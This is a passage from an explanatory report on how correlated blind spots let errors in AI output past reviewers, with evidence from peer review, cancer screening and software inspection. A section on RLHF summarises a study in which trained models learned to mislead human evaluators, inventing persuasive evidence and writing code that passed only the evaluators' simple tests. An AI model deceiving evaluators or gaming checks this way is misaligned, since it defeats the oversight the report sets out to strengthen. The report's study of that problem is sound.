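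Academic researchers have independently found the same problem. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in papers from eight AI and computer security conferences. They found 332 references to works they could not trace in NeurIPS papers from 2020 to 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified about 300 papers with invented references among 17,842 from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.

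AI is not responsible for every bad reference. In Xu and colleagues' data, the share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024, more than half the 2025 rate of 1.61%. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references in computing education papers were ordinary mistakes or valid variants, although 2.3% of the papers at one 2026 conference contained an invented reference.

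The NeurIPS board told Goldman that in 2025 "reviewers were instructed to flag hallucinations". NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) contain no such instruction, though the organisers may have given it elsewhere. Reviewers scored papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and the review form had no question about whether the references existed. NeurIPS's policy on language models (2025) made authors responsible for their references and warned that a paper could lose its publication status if they had not verified references generated by AI. The policy also barred reviewers from sharing a submission with any language model, so they could not have a chatbot check a paper's references, though they could still look up titles by hand.

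Reviewers seem to have understood the task the same way. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Of all 94 respondents, 91.5% held authors mainly responsible for accurate citations, and only 3.2% named reviewers. Checking is also slow. Sixteen researchers needed about a month to go through the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged.

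If 23 in 30 reviewers skip the references, and reviewers' habits are unrelated, nobody checks the references thoroughly in 45% of papers with three reviewers and 26% of papers with five. The real shares are probably higher, because people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys and reviewers in the same field are likely to have similar habits.

At least two of GPTZero's 100 references were so obviously fake that probably nobody read them with care. One listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a note that the link was still to come. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) argues instead that the references escaped detection because each combined several kinds of deception. It classed 66 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Ansari did this work alone and relied on GPTZero's notes,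 but the placeholder names are obvious without any classification.

The main problem in the NeurIPS case was therefore that nobody was assigned to check the references, rather than that several reviewers checked them and all missed the errors. A fourth reviewer using the same form would probably have skipped the references too.

If reviewers did start to check references, they could still share blind spots. Ansari classified about a third of the 100 references as having a link or other identifier that led to a real paper with a different title or authors. A reviewer who only checks that the link works would miss these errors, much as the Latham & Watkins team missed a wrong title after opening the link. Xu and colleagues also found one incorrect title in 16 papers, so a reviewer who searched for that title could find other papers citing it and be reassured.

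The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) offers a more informative case because, according to ACL (2026), its reviewers caught many invented references, and the organisers rejected those submissions. In a final check, senior organisers examined everything an automated system had flagged in the accepted papers and found more than 100 papers citing works that did not exist. ACL did not say how many papers the reviewers had caught, so the share they missed is unknown.

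In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) now describes invented citations as a violation of its code of conduct and again makes authors responsible for preventing them. The review form still has no question about whether references exist.

### What training on human approval does to the errors that remain

Errors in AI output, unlike tumours, can change in response to what people notice, because many developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

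Training can shift the remaining errors towards people's blind spots in two ways. It can remove the easy errors and leave mostly those that are hard to spot, as in the earlier calculation. It can also lead a model to present the same wrong answer more convincingly.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged the models' output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

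The researchers trained the question-answering model in two separate ways, one with a reward based on people's judgements of similar answers and the other with a general reward based on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two AI answers. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they based that reward on how evaluators check them. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

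After training, people approved the models' output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but it was barely more accurate. To see whether the errors had become more convincing, Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The minimum for two evaluators in the table is the square of the rate for one:

| | One evaluator approves a wrong answer, before | After | Two evaluators both approve it, before | After |
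|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | at least 17% | at least 42% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | at least 22% | at least 49% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | at least 9% | at least 23% |

These minimums assume that all the wrong answers were equally hard to recognise. Even so, the minimums for questions after training are higher than the rates for a single evaluator before training. By this estimate, a second evaluator would not have made up for the effect of the training.

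With the specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, up from 42.9% before. Each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been wrong about half the time.

Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after the model's training than before it. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. The evaluators were also different people from those whose ratings had shaped the Chatbot Arena reward. A model trained on one group's preferences had become better at misleading another, which suggests that the two groups shared weaknesses. An organisation's own reviewers could therefore share blind spots with raters they have never met.

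The evaluators' comments and the output show how this happened. The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more persuasive, and the model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less. In one case, it made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

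The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its task, while the untrained model's version passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test the students wrote, and the untrained model's version often failed the first one. A second student who also wrote only a few simple tests would probably have approved the worse program too.

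The programming result is partly due to the study's design, since the researchers rewarded the model directly for passing simple tests. The results for questions are better evidence about human approval, because both rewards came from people's judgements.

Raters have other weaknesses that training can exploit. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were confident, long or flattering. They summarise a 2023 study in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model on votes from a question-and-answer website, and the model learned to write longer, lower-quality answers. Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

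A second reviewer may help more against flattery than against long, confident answers, which are likely to impress both reviewers. Flattery depends more on what the user already believes, so a reviewer who did not write the request and has no stake in the answer might resist it better. None of these experiments tested this.

### Reasons to doubt a general effect

Wen and colleagues studied models that were small even in 2024 and gave people only a few minutes per judgement. Reviewers with more time and access to the original sources might be harder to mislead. The effect also depended on the reward. When the researchers rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, accuracy improved, and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often.

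Developers can train models on correctness when software can check the answer, as it often can with code. But tests can have blind spots too. Some in SWE-Bench Pro accept incomplete fixes, and training on similar tests would give a model little incentive to write complete ones. Legal briefs and policy summaries often have no automatic test of whether the argument is sound, so developers may have to rely more on people's judgement.

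A model can also improve enough to outweigh the effect. With the general reward, the share of wrong answers that an evaluator approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. If a model's errors become that much more convincing, it has to make about a third fewer of them to keep the number that a single reviewer lets through from rising. With two reviewers, it has to make about 56% fewer, assuming all the errors are equally hard to recognise.

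Models have improved by more than that on some tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so failures fell by about three quarters. The flawed tasks make the exact size of the improvement uncertain, and some models may have seen some of the solutions in training. The pass rate also reflects only failures that the tests detect, so we can't tell from it whether models now make fewer of the errors that both tests and people miss.

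People often overlook invented references, and models differ greatly in how many they produce. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for citations on computer science topics, between 14% and 95% were invented, depending on the model. The researchers did not compare training methods, so the reason for the difference is unclear. But the difference is too large for reviewers' blind spots alone to determine how often a model invents references. Some of the references at NeurIPS also had obviously fake authors, which training would have eliminated if it removed every error people readily notice.

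## How can shared blind spots be measured?

A review process's records show which errors each reviewer caught, but not how many they all missed. To estimate that number, an organisation can plant errors in the output or re-check some approved items by a different method. It can also make a statistical estimate using only the overlap between the errors each reviewer caught, but this fails when the reviewers share a blind spot.

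### The missing number

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors in a long document and reviewer B, working separately, finds 35. Of these, 28 are the same:

| | B caught it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A caught it | 28 | 12 |
| A missed it | 7 | ? |

Reviewers A and B together found 47 errors, but the number they both missed is unknown. If it is 3, B missed 3 of the 10 errors that A missed. The conditional miss rate is then 30%, and the reviewers' errors are uncorrelated. If it is 23, B missed 23 of the 30 errors that A missed, the conditional miss rate is 77%, and the correlation is 0.46. The number of errors caught and the rate of agreement are the same in both cases, because a shared miss counts as agreement.

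For this reason, *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used an AI system to look for mistakes in published AI papers, needed two tests. The researchers checked 316 of the system's flags to see how often they were right, but had to insert 90 mistakes into 15 papers to see how many it missed.

### Planting errors

An organisation can measure a shared blind spot by planting errors, showing every one to both reviewers, and counting those that both miss. Software engineers have planted errors since at least 1972, when Mills proposed the method that Briand, El Emam and colleagues describe in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. Mills assumed that testers who catch 80% of the planted errors have also caught about 80% of the real ones.

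The result is accurate only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa, another software engineer, that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on psychology papers. The reviewers caught the first set of planted errors too easily, so Litvak made a harder set of 100, partly by deleting important passages. The best of eleven AI systems caught 71 of these and the worst caught 30.

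All eleven systems missed the same seven errors. If their misses had been independent, each error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of being missed by all eleven. All seven were omissions, such as a missing statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI reviewers caught inserted errors six to seven times more often than omissions. A test that used only inserted errors would not have revealed this blind spot.

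Litvak also considered a way to estimate how common each type of error is in real papers. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, real papers presumably contain ten times as many errors of that type as reviewers find in them. But this doesn't work for a type that no reviewer catches, because there is nothing to multiply.

Airports routinely test security screeners by adding a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag and recording whether the screener notices. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who catch too few to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one airport where screeners caught 88% of these planted threats. But when 51 screeners examined 600 of the images, they judged about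 a third unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. The screeners judged 65% of the images with threats among loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with threats in bags. The hit rate therefore probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch.

The airport's records also gave a miss rate for each threat image, based on an average of about 376 showings, which directly estimates θ, the difficulty function. The rates for images in bags averaged 10%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, two screeners would both miss about 2.2% of such threats, compared with 1% if their misses were independent, so the conditional miss rate would be about 22%. The real overlap is probably larger, because each rate is an average over many bags, and some bags hide a threat better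 than others.

Errors can also be planted in medical work. Evans and colleagues gave their added mammograms fictitious names and records, and no radiologist reported recognising one during routine work. Some of the added cancers came from earlier mammograms that a reader had passed as normal, although the tumour was visible in hindsight. Organisations that review AI output could likewise plant errors that their reviewers have already missed. Otherwise, the people planting errors will tend to choose the kinds they know to look for. Evans and colleagues proposed their method as a regular audit, but their study could not measure joint misses because only one radiologist saw each added case in routine work.

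Published tests of people who review AI output are still rare. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), leading AI companies have had outsiders plant failures to test their AI monitors, but none has published a similar test of the people behind those monitors. The paper proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and the people miss. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests tracking reviewers' catch rate over time, which could show whether they are becoming less vigilant.

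In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. If each expert missed 56% independently, two would both miss about 31%, and shared blind spots would raise that figure. The experts rarely changed their own ratings, even when they seemed to recognise that the AI system's rating was wrong. An organisation should therefore check both whether reviewers noticed the planted errors and whether those errors remain in the final version.

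The test must also allow reviewers as much time and effort as their ordinary work does. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 32% of the defects planted in financial briefs when it could look up one figure, and 100% when it could look up nine.

### Do test scores predict real performance?

Readers' scores on test sets are only weakly related to the cancers they miss in real screening. *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2021) compared the two for 536 English readers, using scores from PERFORMS, the British test sets of difficult mammograms. The correlation was 0.23, so test scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation between readers in missed cancers.

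Chance explains some of this weakness. A reader who does 1,500 first readings a year sees about 40 cancers in three years, and the second reader typically catches three or four that the first one missed. With so few misses, even a perfect test could not predict them closely.

A more serious problem for measuring blind spots is that the researchers counted a real-life miss only if the second reader had caught the cancer, so the study can't show whether PERFORMS predicts the cancers that both readers miss.

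*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the test results of 41 readers in Australia with later changes in their real detection rates. Sensitivity on the test correlated with the change (0.69). But an overall measure of how well readers told cancers from normal cases had almost no correlation with it (0.07), and the readers who improved had lower specificity on the test. The test may mainly have identified readers who were willing to flag more cases.

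Test scores are more useful for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many real errors they miss. They can identify very weak reviewers. *Breast imaging readers’ performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025), an international study, found extremely low cancer detection in 2.7% of readers. But a test can make reviewers look much better than they are, as it did for the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study.

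### Calculating the overlap

With a list of known errors, an organisation can calculate how far two reviewers' misses overlap. It needs each reviewer's separate decision, recorded before either sees the other's. Let *a* be the number of errors both caught, *b* the number only the first caught, *c* the number only the second caught and *d* the number both missed. Then:

conditional miss rate = d / (c + d)

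φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

In the Danish screening data, both readers caught 301 cancers, only the first caught 78, only the second caught 55, and both missed 144. The second reader therefore missed 144 of the 199 cancers that the first missed, a conditional miss rate of 72%. The error correlation, φ, is 0.51.

The list of errors must include those that both reviewers missed. In the Danish data, only follow-up revealed the 144 joint misses. Without them, φ would be −0.18, as if each reader were especially good at catching what the other missed.

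The correlation can also be misleading when one reviewer is much better than the other. Suppose the first misses 10% of errors and the second misses 40%, including all of those that the first missed. The second reviewer then adds nothing, but φ is only 0.41. The conditional miss rate, at 100%, shows the problem clearly.

Neither figure shows why the misses overlap. Averaging across error types can also hide a blind spot that affects only one type, so it helps to calculate both figures separately for each type.

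### How many known errors are enough?

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether its second reviewer's conditional miss rate is nearer 30% or 60%. It needs about 20 errors that the first reviewer missed, because only those count towards the rate. It could conclude that the rate is nearer 60% if the second reviewer also misses at least 10 of them. It would wrongly reach that conclusion 5% of the time if the true rate is 30%, and fail to reach it 13% of the time if the true rate is 60%.

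The number of known errors must be much larger than the number of misses needed, because the first reviewer will catch most of the errors. If the first reviewer misses 22%, 91 known errors will produce 20 misses on average, and about 115 will give a 90% chance of at least 20. If the first reviewer misses only 10%, it takes 200 known errors to produce 20 misses on average.

Comparing two pairs of reviewers requires more known errors than measuring one pair. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, each pair needs about 42 errors that its first reviewer missed. If the first reviewer misses 22% of errors, that requires roughly 190 known errors per pair.

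These numbers apply separately to each type of error the organisation wants to judge. Planting errors is practical because, if one statement in 100 is wrong, finding 91 natural errors would mean thoroughly checking about 9,100 statements.

### Following up approved items

Planted errors can show only how reviewers handle the problems that somebody thought to plant. To find other problems, an organisation can check a random sample of the items its reviewers approved more thoroughly, for instance by reading every cited source in full. It can also record errors discovered later.

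Suppose reviewers approve 10,000 statements, and a thorough check of 300 of them finds 6 errors. That is 2%, so about 200 errors probably got through, although the true number could plausibly be from 90 to 430. If the reviewers had caught 800 other errors, they would have missed about 20% of the total. Even if the check of 300 had found no errors, up to 1% of the approved statements, or 100, could still be wrong (at 95% confidence).

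*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies take random samples of AI-written code changes and data analyses, and record whether people found each defect during review, after review or after the work was in use. The paper warns that later checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones, in which case they would have the same blind spot as the review.

Breast screening programs track all the women they clear. In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, which used 122,969 examinations, double reading had a sensitivity of 78.6% when interval cancers counted as misses.

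A problem discovered late is not always a reviewer's mistake, so someone has to judge what the reviewers could have seen. Jiang and colleagues had two experienced radiologists do this for the Australian cancers. In AI text, a false claim that no reviewer could have detected from the sources available at the time would be equivalent to a tumour that left no visible sign.

Repeating the measurement shows whether reviewers are improving. In *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989) examined 158 interval cancers from five two-year periods in a Dutch city. They judged that technical or reader error had caused 26% to be missed, and missed cancers did not become less common as the programme went on.

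### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture-recapture seems to avoid the need for planted errors or follow-up. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, and then see what share of a second catch has marks. In a review, the errors that A found are the marked animals, and B's review is the second catch. If A found *n*₁ errors, B found *n*₂ and *m* were the same, the estimated total is:

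N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In the example at the start of this section, A caught 28 of the 35 errors that B found, or 80%. If the 40 errors A found are also 80% of all the errors, there must be 40 × 35 / 28 = 50 in total. Together the reviewers found 47, so three seem to remain.

Now suppose the document contains 20 more errors in a shared blind spot. Neither reviewer finds them, so the three numbers in the formula don't change. The estimate is still 50, but the true total is 70, and 23 errors remain.

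The method also fails when some errors are harder to see than others, because it assumes that an error one reviewer missed is no harder than average for the other to find. In the earlier example of 80 easy and 20 hard errors, two reviewers of kind A would each find 78 on average, with 72.4 in common. Together they would have found 83.6 errors out of an estimated total of 84, leaving an estimated 0.4 when 16.4 actually remain. For the Danish readers, the formula gives 14 cancers missed by both, while follow-up found 144. Many of those 144 were probably not visible on the mammogram, but even if only one in six was visible, that would be 24 cancers, and the estimate would be too low.

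In this example, pairing a reviewer of kind A with one of kind B would give a safer estimate of about 103 errors, slightly more than the true 100, because each finds many of the errors that are hard for the other.

When Eick and colleagues first applied the method to software inspections in the early 1990s, they did not know how many defects the documents contained. The inspectors they asked found the estimates plausible, but inspectors are poorly placed to judge how many errors they have all missed.

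Briand and colleagues ran a stricter test, using documents with a known list of defects. Software professionals at NASA had separately inspected four requirements documents, each in two versions. The researchers combined the inspectors' results into every possible team of a given size and compared the estimates from several variants of the method with the known totals. Most estimates were too low. With two or three inspectors, no variant was accurate enough, and the most suitable one for three had a median error of more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, variants that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Even these errors may be understated, because the known defects in some of the documents were the ones people had found later in development, so the totals left out any that nobody noticed.

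Researchers disagree about whether past experience can correct the estimates. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimated the remaining faults, but that a correction based on experience improved its estimates. However, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) adjusted estimates by the size of earlier estimation errors and found theoretical limits to this approach, which the data confirmed. Such a correction would be especially doubtful for AI output, because a new model can change the share of errors that reviewers overlook.

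Capture-recapture still takes little work to calculate when reviewers work separately. If the estimated number of remaining errors is high, the document probably needs another review, but a low estimate may mean either that the reviewers found nearly everything or that they missed the same errors.

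## How should a process with several reviewers be arranged?

A second reviewer usually helps most by knowing, doing or looking for something the first did not. Much of the evidence comes from screening, and researchers have tested only parts of this claim on AI output.

### Judging before seeing another answer

Where possible, each reviewer should record a judgement before seeing a colleague's decision or an AI system's output. Evidence from cancer screening supports hiding the system's output more strongly than hiding a colleague's decision. In England, hiding the first reader's decision did little to reduce the number of cancers that both readers missed, but readers who saw computer marks missed more of the cancers that the computer had left unmarked.

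Experiments on AI output have had similar results. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was correct on 87.7% of the sentences, single raters on 75.1%, and majority votes of five or six raters on 80.6%. If five raters with 75.1% accuracy had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been correct about 90% of the time, so the raters seem to have shared many of their errors.

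The researchers then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's work, focusing on the sentences it was least confident about. Raters who saw its verdicts, explanations and confidence relied on it too much. Those who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did better when the fact-checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. With practice, though, raters stopped benefiting from the evidence, and the verdicts made them less accurate.

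Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan, and took the most common answer of three raters. On questions that the AI model Sonnet got wrong, raters without help were right 36.7% of the time, while raters who had seen three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it), because the raters with help did better where Sonnet was right. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that its reviewers were correcting fewer of the AI's errors. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

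Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide first. Deciding first doesn't fully protect reviewers, since the radiologists in Pesapane's experiment still changed about a third of their correct first opinions to match altered AI suggestions. The first judgement should therefore stay on record even if the reviewer later changes it. A colleague can then check the changed judgements, and the organisation can calculate how often its reviewers miss the same errors.

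Reviewers can't check an AI-written brief without seeing the AI's answer. The closest they could come to answering independently is to list what the brief should contain before opening it. This might help them notice omissions, but it is an inference from the other evidence, not a tested method.

### Reviewers who differ

The best evidence for mixing reviewers comes from the Dutch radiographers and from the students who looked for faults by reading code or testing it. There is also some evidence from AI oversight, where Shi and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. People without help were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Picking the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

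But the researchers found no reliable way to pick. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, even the best selection rule for each averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone.

Jain and colleagues had more success with a simple rule. They ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. People then judged the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. The fact-checker had judged 60.5% of those sentences correctly, while the people judged 71.3% correctly, which raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the people also saw the search evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The rule worked because the system's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, which an organisation would need to confirm for its own system.

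Reviewers can differ in role, information or method. One lawyer might read a brief as opposing counsel would, while another compares it with the client's file. One programmer might read a code change while another tries to break it. These examples are extrapolations. In breast screening, patients' earlier mammograms sometimes falsely reassured both the original readers and the arbitrators. Giving every reviewer the same background material could similarly lead them all to make the same error.

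### One owner for each check

Invented references can get through when several people review a paper but none of them has to check the references, as happened at NeurIPS. Assigning each check to one person can prevent this. Examples include checking whether the references exist, whether the figures match their sources and whether anything required is missing.

Whether such a division reduces errors is untested, but people and AI systems seem to notice different things when they review scientific papers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), AI reviewers commented more on technical details and the validity of claims, while people commented more on higher-level concerns. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from the AAAI-26 conference, where papers received both AI and human reviews. Among reviewers and senior organisers, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had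 found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Among people who had submitted papers, only 34.4% thought the AI review had raised important points that the human reviews had left out. The survey measured opinions and did not count the errors each kind of review found.

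When an AI system is assigned a check, someone still needs to confirm what it flags. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists rated reviews of papers from Nature journals. They judged 92.3% of the best human reviewer's criticisms correct, and the rates for the three AI reviewers were 6 to 10 percentage points lower. However, they considered the AI reviewers' correct criticisms more significant.

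Dividing the checks among reviewers also has a drawback, because nobody else will catch a lapse by the person responsible for a check. A second reader is good at catching conspicuous errors that the first missed by chance. It therefore makes sense to assign two people to any check where a miss would do serious harm and most misses are lapses of attention, and to divide the other checks.

### Testing a lone flag

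When one screening reader sees something suspicious, the clinic can take more images or do a biopsy. A vote among people looking at the same X-ray adds little new information, which may be partly why the London arbitrators dismissed most of the cancers that only the AI system had flagged.

For AI output, the equivalent of the clinic often takes little effort. A reviewer can open the cited case, recalculate the figure or run the code. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, a mixed pair caught 97 errors, but an arbitrator cut that to 81. The pair disagreed about roughly 200 statements, and looking up each of those would have kept all 97 errors if the lookup always gave the right answer. A reliable test of disputed answers would also have achieved the gain that Shi and colleagues' selection rules did not.

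Screening programmes arbitrate partly because a recall worries the woman and takes up a clinic appointment. A lookup takes only a few minutes, so reviewers of AI output have less reason to vote first. This is an inference from screening, but it would be easy to compare lookups with votes directly on AI output.

A lookup can't settle some flags, such as whether a summary is fair or an argument is persuasive. For these, the arbitrator should at least know where the reviewer saw a problem and why they flagged it, because cancer-screening panels that knew where to look appear to have dismissed fewer real cancers. Dismissed flags also deserve follow-up, because people whose flags were dismissed in screening still had a higher risk of a later cancer.

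### An AI system as the second reviewer

An AI reviewer is cheap and doesn't get tired, but it has to make different errors from a human reviewer to find what that person misses. It also has to differ from the model that wrote the output to find that model's mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracies, because two accurate models often agree simply by both being right. For multiple-choice questions with *n* options and two models whose accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂:

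chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would pick the right answer on 49% of the questions and the same wrong answer on 3% (0.09/3), if their wrong answers are spread evenly. Chance agreement is therefore 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. CAPA counts two different wrong answers to the same question as disagreement, which a simple error correlation would miss. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

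Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Models also judged similar models too generously. Nine models marked the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher marks, even after adjusting for accuracy.

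The study measured similarity using multiple-choice questions, and its models are now old. It found a correlation but did not establish a cause. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among those that shared a developer or underlying design.

Newer work on panels of AI judges supports the trend. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each judged 91–93% of the test items correctly, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors had been independent. The team also trained three smaller models with a common method for teaching models people's preferences. The smaller models' errors became slightly less correlated, so this kind of training alone does not seem to explain the overlap.

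In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike. All but one of the more elaborate ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. The exception was unstable, recovering more on one dataset but doing worse than a simple majority vote on another.

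An AI reviewer is more likely to differ from a person than from another leading model. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a group of specially trained models and a panel of senior experts judged the same 89 items:

| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 24 | 32 |
| AI wrong | 13 | 20 |

The AI was wrong on 20 of the 52 items that the experts got wrong (38%), almost the same as its overall error rate of 37%. So the two sets of errors were close to independent. But the experts were right on only 37 of the 89 items, which suggests the task required difficult judgement and was quite unlike checking a document for mistakes.

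An AI reviewer can therefore catch some errors that a second person would miss, but it will tend to accept mistakes that the model that wrote the text would also accept. Changing how it checks the text probably helps more than switching to a different brand of model, because a reviewer that has to open every reference or run the code works with information that the writing model may not have used. In *Counting the Bandages*, for instance, the AI reviewer of financial briefs caught far more planted defects when it could look up more figures.

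### Keeping reviewers attentive when errors are rare

Even a well-chosen reviewer adds little without effort, and a good AI system gives people less reason to make that effort. The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their research, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rare. An organisation may then rationally accept occasional failures, delay adopting the AI system or use a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

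Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the reasoning mathematically. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes effort *e* corrects an error with probability *q*(*e*). Then:

share of final outputs that are right = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

A reviewer who accepts everything without checking is still right 1 − *p* of the time, where *p* is the AI's error rate. If the organisation pays a reward *R* for each correct output, a little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by *R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*), where *q*′(*e*) is the gain in corrections from that effort. To keep effort constant as *p* falls, *R* has to rise in proportion to 1/*p*. If the AI improves from one error in 10 outputs to one in 1,000, the reward has to be a hundred times as high.

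More complicated rewards for accuracy do not avoid the problem, although the required pay may rise more slowly. The proof also covers paying reviewers for agreeing with each other. A second reviewer can have an even weaker incentive. If pay depends on whether the final version is right, and the first reviewer catches 78% of the errors, only 22% are left for the second to find. By the same formula, the second would need about 4.5 times the reward to make the same effort.

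Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for catching them. The reviewers' incentive then depends on how many errors the organisation plants, not on how many the AI makes. In their simplest model, if one item in 20 contains a planted error and the bonus is worth 20 times the cost of checking one item with full effort, reviewers catch half of the AI's errors, however rare those are.

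The model assumes that reviewers respond only to pay and cannot recognise planted items. Professional pride and fear of blame presumably motivate many real reviewers too. Planting items can restore reviewers' attention, but it does not remove a blind spot that nobody knew to test for.

### Relying on the other reviewer

People may also check less because they expect a colleague to check. Psychologists call this social loafing, which *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) defines as putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone.

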